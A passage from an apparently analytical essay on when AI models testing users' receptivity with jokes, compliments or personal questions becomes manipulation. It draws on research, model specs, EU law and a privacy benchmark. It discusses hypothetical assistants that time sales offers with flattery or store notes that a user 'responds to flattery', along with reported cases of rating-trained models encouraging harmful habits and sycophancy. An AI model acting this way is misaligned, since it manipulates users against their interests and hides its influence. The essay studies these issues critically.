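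Selecting users by how they respond to a joke wouldn't necessarily increase an assistant's total influence. Suppose that 35 of every 100 users play along with the joke, and that an argument shifts their opinions by an average of 12 points, compared with 8 for the other 65. Arguing with only the playful users would produce a total shift of 420 points, compared with 940 for arguing with everyone. Since an extra conversation costs a company very little, the company would normally do better to skip the test and have the assistant argue with everyone.

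The test becomes useful if a failed or unwelcome attempt at persuasion does damage, for instance by driving users away. If the harm to the company from each attempt cancels out 10 points of persuasion, arguing with everyone produces a net loss of 60 points, while arguing only with the playful users produces a gain of 70. The covert experiment suggests that such harm occurs, though the researchers didn't measure whether it was smaller among users who enjoyed banter. Choosing targets this way could be more valuable to someone trying to extract personal data or money, since a suspicious target may report the attempt.

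Researchers could test both possibilities in one experiment. An assistant would open with a joke for a random half of users and write plainly to the others. Later, it would present an argument for a position to a random half of each group and discuss something neutral with the rest. If jokes make people easier to influence, the argument should have more effect across the whole group that got a joke, including the people who ignored it. If jokes only reveal who is easy to influence, the argument should work equally well in both groups, but within the joke group it should have more effect on those who played along.

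## When testing receptivity is acceptable and when it is manipulation

An assistant that jokes to test a user's reaction could use the reply to decide whether to keep joking, or to pick a good moment to sell the user something. Most people would object far more to the second use, even if the joke were the same. Whether the test is wrong therefore depends partly on what the assistant does with the reply, what the user knows about it and whether the user can make it stop. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which of these matters most.

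### Small tests as ordinary tact

According to the most lenient view, a small test is just good manners. A new colleague who makes a mild joke at lunch and drops it when nobody smiles has tested the others without wronging them. The joke takes a few seconds, and the others can let it pass without having to refuse anything. Asking permission first would interrupt them more than the joke itself and would spoil it. It also matters little that the colleague doesn't announce the purpose, because the others would hardly feel deceived if they later learned that the joke was partly a way to get to know them.

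This comparison leaves out much of what keeps human tact harmless. People who joke risk embarrassment, which gives them a reason to be careful, and they soon forget most of the reactions they get. An assistant can repeat a joke to millions of people and may record how each of them reacted. The company behind the assistant may also earn more when a conversation lasts longer, unlike the employer of the colleague at lunch.

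Small harms can also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that staying too long on an online platform may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but can take up years over a lifetime. Jokes alone waste little time, since ten unwelcome jokes a day, at three seconds each, add up to about three hours a year. Engagement hooks that keep someone talking for an extra ten minutes a day take up about 60 hours.

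Companies can also ask users once whether they want jokes, or offer a personality setting, rather than asking every time or not at all. Tact is still a good defense of small remarks that users can easily brush off. But it doesn't justify whatever the assistant does with the reply afterwards, because a colleague who jokes at lunch doesn't keep a record of how people react.

### Influence that the person can't see

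The philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is wrong because the influence is hidden. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), they define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion is different because people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. Manipulation can be wrong even when it does no measurable damage, because people who don't know that someone is influencing them can't consent to the influence and may fail to resist it.

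A joke told secretly to test a user's receptivity is covert, but the test alone doesn't influence the user's decisions. If the assistant uses the reply only to choose between a light and a plain style, it isn't steering a decision or exploiting a weakness. It does both if it uses the reply to work out when the user is least likely to think carefully about a purchase. A test can therefore be innocent when the assistant makes it and become part of a manipulation later.

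One difficulty for the hidden-influence view is that people can manipulate each other openly. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of guilt trips. A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with "I'll be so lonely without you" is openly pressuring the user, and the user may still stay. Defenders of the view could call this pressure mild coercion, but the user is free to leave and faces no threat. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman conclude that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

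Covertness is also very common. Carroll and colleagues point out that many AI systems may already count as covert because people don't understand how they work. Someone who writes short messages and gets shorter answers probably hasn't noticed the change, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure by asking people whether they noticed something, because the question itself prompts some of them to say yes.

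### Users as research subjects

A company that learns by trying things out on people is running experiments, and experiments on people have long-established rules. In the United States, researchers with federal funding generally need approval from an independent review board and informed consent from their subjects. Companies don't have to meet these standards when they run A/B tests, and few of these tests get an ethical review.

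*Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, discusses systems that experiment by themselves. Companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and the paper calls the ethical questions urgent, partly because some common safeguards may not work on these systems. It doesn't propose a particular set of protections, but the case for protecting users is easy to make. A probing assistant, much like an experimenter, exposes users to remarks they may not like in order to learn from their reactions, and users can't decline a test they don't know about.

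Facebook's experiment on emotions, published in 2014, shows why people object to an experiment even when its effects are small. For a week, in a study of more than half a million people, the company showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The first group used 0.1 percent fewer positive words in their own posts, and the second used 0.07 percent fewer negative words. The users had agreed only by accepting the terms of service. They didn't know they were in an experiment and couldn't opt out.

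Raquel Benbunan-Fich (2017) distinguishes ordinary tests of a design from experiments in which a company deliberately deceives people. The dating site OkCupid ran a deceptive experiment when it told some pairs of users that they were good matches although its algorithm had predicted otherwise. A joke made to test a user's reaction is more like a design test, but an insincere compliment resembles OkCupid's false matches because the test works only if the user believes something untrue.

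Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, defends some experiments that companies run without consent. She imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them how much their peers save. The executive could send everyone this letter, or send everyone the usual one, and nobody would accuse her of experimenting. If she sends each letter to a random half of the staff to see which helps, people may be outraged. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion", because imposing an untested choice on everyone also exposes people to unknown effects without their consent, and nobody learns anything from it. By the same reasoning, a company that makes its assistant chatty for everyone on a hunch is no more respectful of users than one that first tries it on half of them.

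Meyer defends an experiment only if it carries little risk, it isn't a way to extract money from users, and the people exposed to it are among those who stand to benefit. She thinks the company may skip consent only if asking for it would spoil the results. She also favors independent review and telling people afterwards. If a company gets important results and decides not to act on them, she thinks it may have a duty to publish them.

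Critics doubt that companies will respect such limits. The legal scholar Ryan Calo replied to Meyer that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of customers, and he favors review boards for consumer experiments. Mary Gray pointed out that experiments look less attractive to people who have been harmed by them. Meyer answers that if users are vulnerable, an untested product should worry us as much as a test.

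That answer works only if the company would have been entitled to give either version to everyone. A mildly chatty assistant meets this condition, but one that flatters people at their expense doesn't, so a company can't justify giving it to half its users for the sake of a comparison. What the company measures also matters, as OpenAI learned when users in an A/B test liked the sycophantic update that it later withdrew.

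A test within one conversation can meet Meyer's conditions better than most A/B tests, since the person who puts up with the joke also benefits if the assistant adapts. When the company uses the reaction to train its next model, most of the benefit goes to the company and other users. In either case, a consent form for every joke would be absurd, but an independent board could review the practice once, and the company could tell users in one sentence that the assistant sometimes tries a lighter tone and watches how they respond. Such a notice would change few people's reactions to a particular joke, so the company could hardly argue that it would spoil the results.

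### When nobody clearly intended anything

An assistant may learn to manipulate people without any human wanting it to. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose considering incentive, intent, covertness and harm separately.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a person. The spreadsheet joke could have two such paths:

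- joke → user's mood → thumbs-up
- joke → user's reply → assistant's knowledge of the user → better later answers → higher rating for the conversation

Training rewards testing a user's receptivity only when the reward depends on what the assistant learns from the user's reaction. In either case, the possibility of a reward doesn't prove that the assistant jokes for that reason, since it may never happen on the rewarded behavior during training.

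*Intent* is meant to fill that gap. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behavior if they can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior will affect some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact version, in which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An assistant meets the first two conditions, because it can write a plain answer instead of a joke and it sees the reply. It is much harder to establish whether the assistant foresees a useful reply, though researchers could test this by telling it to expect either one question or twenty.

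Carroll and colleagues cite a less demanding view, held by some philosophers, that people can manipulate others without being aware of it if they want a certain outcome and are reckless about how they get it. This view better describes a company that trains a model to win approval without checking how the model does so.

*Covertness* is how little the person knows about the attempt to influence them. *Harm* is harder to define. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, so a researcher has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with how they were before the conversation is not enough, because people's moods and opinions change anyway, and many changes are good for them. People also disagree about whether an influence that leaves someone better off can still harm them by bypassing their judgment, as a well-chosen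 default on an organ donor form might.

This approach allows a judgment even when information about one question is missing. In the experiments where models trained on user ratings learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, the incentive and the harm were clear, but the models' written reasoning described the advice as good for the user. A definition that required a bad motive might not have counted this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become.

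However, four separate findings don't settle whether an assistant is being manipulative. People can still excuse it for lacking intent or criticize it for being covert. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation has no agreed definition, and that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that courts could attribute to the AI its designers' intentions or the product's purpose, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. Foreseeability is the most promising test for friendly remarks, since a company can measure how a chattier model affects people without knowing why the model makes each joke.

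### Five questions about a test

These views give different reasons for concern, and each suggests something to ask about a particular test.

Testing receptivity to adjust the assistant's tone serves the user, while testing it to find out when the user is likely to spend money serves the seller. Many tests serve both, because companies earn money by being useful. It helps to ask whether the user would want the assistant to act on what it learned.

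OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses part of this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that tests users with jokes could make either mistake. It might treat a laugh as proof that it is helping, or conclude from a few laughs that the user really wants a companion.

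An assistant doesn't have to announce every test of receptivity, but it should be able to say openly what it was doing without undermining the test. Saying "I made a joke to see whether you'd like a lighter tone" is slightly awkward but harmless, while saying "I praised your work to see whether you were in the mood to buy" would defeat the purpose of the praise.

Anthropic proposes a similar check in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior it wants from its model Claude. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic adds that people need to be able to trust what AIs say, both about the world and about the AIs themselves. Jokes make this standard hard to meet, since a model may not know why it made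 one. A company that has tested its model can explain the jokes more reliably. Openness also isn't enough by itself, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is done openly.

Small tests can be defended as tact only if the user can stop the remarks by ignoring them or saying no, without having to argue or getting worse help. Silence or a polite answer doesn't give the assistant permission to become more personal.

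How long an assistant should heed a rebuff is less clear. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the revised Spec, a model should not save a request made in one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This protects someone who wrote curtly because of a deadline. But an assistant that saves nothing will make the same kind of joke in the next conversation, and the user will have to reject it again. A reasonable compromise is to save a clear refusal ("No jokes, please") if the user wants it to last, and to let a terse reply affect only the current conversation.

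**Does the assistant store the result?** A stored reaction can affect later conversations, after the user has forgotten the joke. Other people and systems could also use it for other purposes. Under Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, information that is appropriate in the setting where someone shared it may be inappropriate elsewhere, even if it was never secret. According to KIberblick, the revised Spec uses the same idea. For example, it says that if a user has told the model she is pregnant, the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

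Current models have trouble with such limits. For *HUSH-Bench* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues wrote conversation histories that each contained a sensitive disclosure, then had four models answer 2,400 harmless requests that didn't call for it. In one case, the user wanted a quiet Saturday that would help them "feel like myself again". A model could draw on the history to suggest sketching and a bike ride, which the user enjoyed, but it overstepped if it mentioned the user's gender transition and support group.

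A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much the assistant used earlier information without being asked. With no history, all four models scored close to 0. With the full history, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 11.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.9, Qwen3.5-9B 82.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83.0. The large gap between models suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem, and adding one sentence that called for restraint also helped considerably. The scores don't represent everyday use, because the researchers planted a sensitive disclosure in every history and chose requests that might lead a model to mention it.

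In another experiment, the models were explicitly invited to use earlier context. This raised their use of the disclosure by 27 to 41 points, but the judge rated the answers about as helpful as before, and the models more often went beyond what the request justified. So using personal history doesn't necessarily improve an answer, even when the model has permission to use it.

**How vulnerable is the user?** A lonely, distressed or very young person may be less able to brush off a friendly remark, and would be hurt more if the assistant misused the reply. But an assistant may have to learn something personal to discover that a user is vulnerable, and what it learns could help it exploit the user as well as protect them. It is therefore safer to be careful with everyone than to probe each user for weaknesses.

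Some of these questions matter more than others. A test is part of a manipulation if the answer serves someone else at the user's expense and the method works only while the user doesn't understand it, even if the assistant stores nothing and the user is a confident adult. Storing the answer or testing a vulnerable user doesn't make an honest test dishonest, but it increases the harm a mistake could do, so the assistant needs to take more care.

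### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four invented cases.

| | Joke dropped after a terse reply | Compliment used to time a sales offer | Personal question to a teenager doing homework | Memory entry: "responds to flattery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose? | The user's | The seller's | Depends on the question | Anyone who wants to influence the user |
| Could the assistant admit it? | Yes | Not without spoiling it | Only if it has a good reason to ask | Hardly |
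| Does a rebuff end it? | Yes | It may only delay the offer | A teenager may not give one | No, unless the entry goes too |
| Does it store the result? | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Is the user vulnerable? | Not especially | It varies | Yes, because of age | The entry records a weakness |

#### The dropped joke

In the spreadsheet example, the user replies "Fixed. Totals are off now," and the assistant stops joking. This is acceptable even if the joke was a deliberate test. The user lost a few seconds, got a style that suited them better, and probably wouldn't mind if the assistant explained what it had done. It would be different if the assistant became less helpful after the terse reply, because the user would then be penalized for not joking back.

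OpenAI's revision makes such adjustments more important. The company removed most of its detailed style instructions, and KIberblick reports that it wants the model's style to depend more on users' preferences, so the model needs some way to learn them. The rules on context cover how the model should use what it already knows, but they don't settle whether it may make a joke to find out more. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, and argues that these were never just matters of style. Without them, it is less clear how much unprompted interest in the user OpenAI wants its models to show.

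#### The well-timed compliment

A user asks a shop's AI assistant to compare two pairs of running shoes and mentions training for a first marathon. The assistant praises the training plan. If the user replies warmly, it immediately offers a $60 coaching subscription. Otherwise, it waits and tries another compliment.

Human sales staff do this too, but customers know to discount a seller's praise. Someone who asked an assistant for a comparison may think they are getting advice. If the subscription were good value and the praise deserved, the harm would be smaller, but the assistant would still be using the user's good mood to make them less critical of the offer. The shop could avoid the problem by showing every customer the same clearly labeled offer after the comparison. If that would sell far fewer subscriptions, many customers were subscribing because of the compliment.

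The EU's AI Act probably doesn't prohibit this mild case of manipulation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior substantially, but only if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An unnecessary $60 subscription is unlikely to qualify as significant harm, and according to the Act's introduction, common, lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. The EU's general consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it may be more useful to the customer.

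The word "purposefully" is also unclear. Suppose the shop rewarded its assistant only for sales, and the assistant learned the compliment trick during training. The Act covers distortions that are a system's effect but not its objective, but the technique must still be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing about a draft of the law, suggested identifying such techniques by incentives, intent and covertness. The incentive here is obvious and the timing is covert, so the case would depend on what counts as intent in a trained system.

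Developers' own rules are stricter in some respects. Anthropic ranks ethical behavior above helpfulness to the businesses that use Claude, and its constitution bars those businesses from using Claude to manipulate users against their interests. This leaves open whether a purchase the customer is happy with counts as against their interests. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI lets developers direct the model within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct it within the developers' constraints. OpenAI (2025) sets one such boundary by committing not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged. A compliment repeated to every promising customer is both targeted and scaled, but OpenAI may have had propaganda in mind rather than sales.

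#### The question to a teenager

Suppose a 14-year-old asks an AI assistant for help with fractions. "Have you done common denominators yet?" is a question about the task, and the assistant can use the answer to give a better explanation. "Do you have friends you can study with?" is more personal. A teacher might ask it out of concern, and the answer could lead to good advice. But a company could also learn from the answer that the teenager is lonely and likely to keep talking.

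Adults often answer a machine's small talk out of politeness, and a teenager who is used to answering teachers may find it even harder to ignore a personal question. The teenager may also have little idea of what the assistant remembers. Small talk does little to help with homework, so a sensible default is for the assistant not to start personal conversations. But if the teenager writes "I'm the only one in class who doesn't get this and everyone laughs at me," the assistant should respond warmly to the distress. Doing so doesn't intrude on the teenager's privacy, because the teenager raised the subject.

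Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but again only where they substantially distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A single question about a user's friends would not meet these conditions, but months of questions that drew a lonely teenager away from other people might. A court would have to decide when the individual remarks became a harmful practice.

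Laws on companion chatbots deal with other parts of the problem. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors, and have a procedure for responding to any user's suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction before the bill passed. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

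Neither of these laws determines whether an assistant may ask a teenager about their friends. It's unclear whether California's would even apply to a homework session. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People can use the same general assistant for both schoolwork and personal conversations. A reminder after three hours would also come too late for someone who spends 20 minutes on homework, and it wouldn't explain why the assistant had asked about their friends.

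#### The note about flattery

After several conversations, an assistant might save the entry "User responds well to flattery." Even if it reached this conclusion without deliberately testing anyone, saving it is worse than testing the user with a joke, then dropping the joke and forgetting it. The entry probably wouldn't help the assistant with a task such as improving a spreadsheet, but the assistant could use it to influence the user in any later conversation, including conversations about money or health.

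A small change in an entry's wording can change its purpose. "User likes encouragement when learning something new" could help the assistant explain things without discouraging the user. The encouragement would need to be accurate, but the assistant could show the user this entry without embarrassment. Someone who found the entry about flattery would probably want to know how the assistant had used it. If the user had written "I know I'm a sucker for praise, so be blunt with me," the assistant could save that too, since the user supplied the information and decided how it should be used.

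OpenAI's revised rules on memory are more useful here than the laws. As KIberblick describes them, the model must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and the model should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used their history. An assistant that flattered someone because of a saved entry would break at least the rule about better answers. The rules are less clear about whether it may save the entry at all. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

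Anthropic's constitution warns against technology that "optimizes for people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment". Flattery fits this description well, but Anthropic and the user may disagree about when enjoyable encouragement becomes harmful. The entry about flattery gives an assistant a reason to always err on the side of being pleasant.

The misuse would also be difficult to detect, because an assistant would call a plan brilliant without mentioning that the user responds well to flattery. Xu and colleagues scored answers in which the use of personal history was visible, and note that silent profiling and hidden influence need separate measurements. To test for the effect, a researcher could give the model the same mediocre plan many times, with and without the entry, and compare how much it praised the plan and how many faults it mentioned.

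Deleting the entry might not solve the problem either. When Xu and colleagues used memory systems that retrieved only parts of a user's history, the marked disclosure reached the model in 23 to 30 percent of cases. Three of the four models still used a great deal of personal history, partly because related entries and summaries remained. An assistant whose note about flattery was deleted could draw the same conclusion again from saved conversations in which the flattery had worked.
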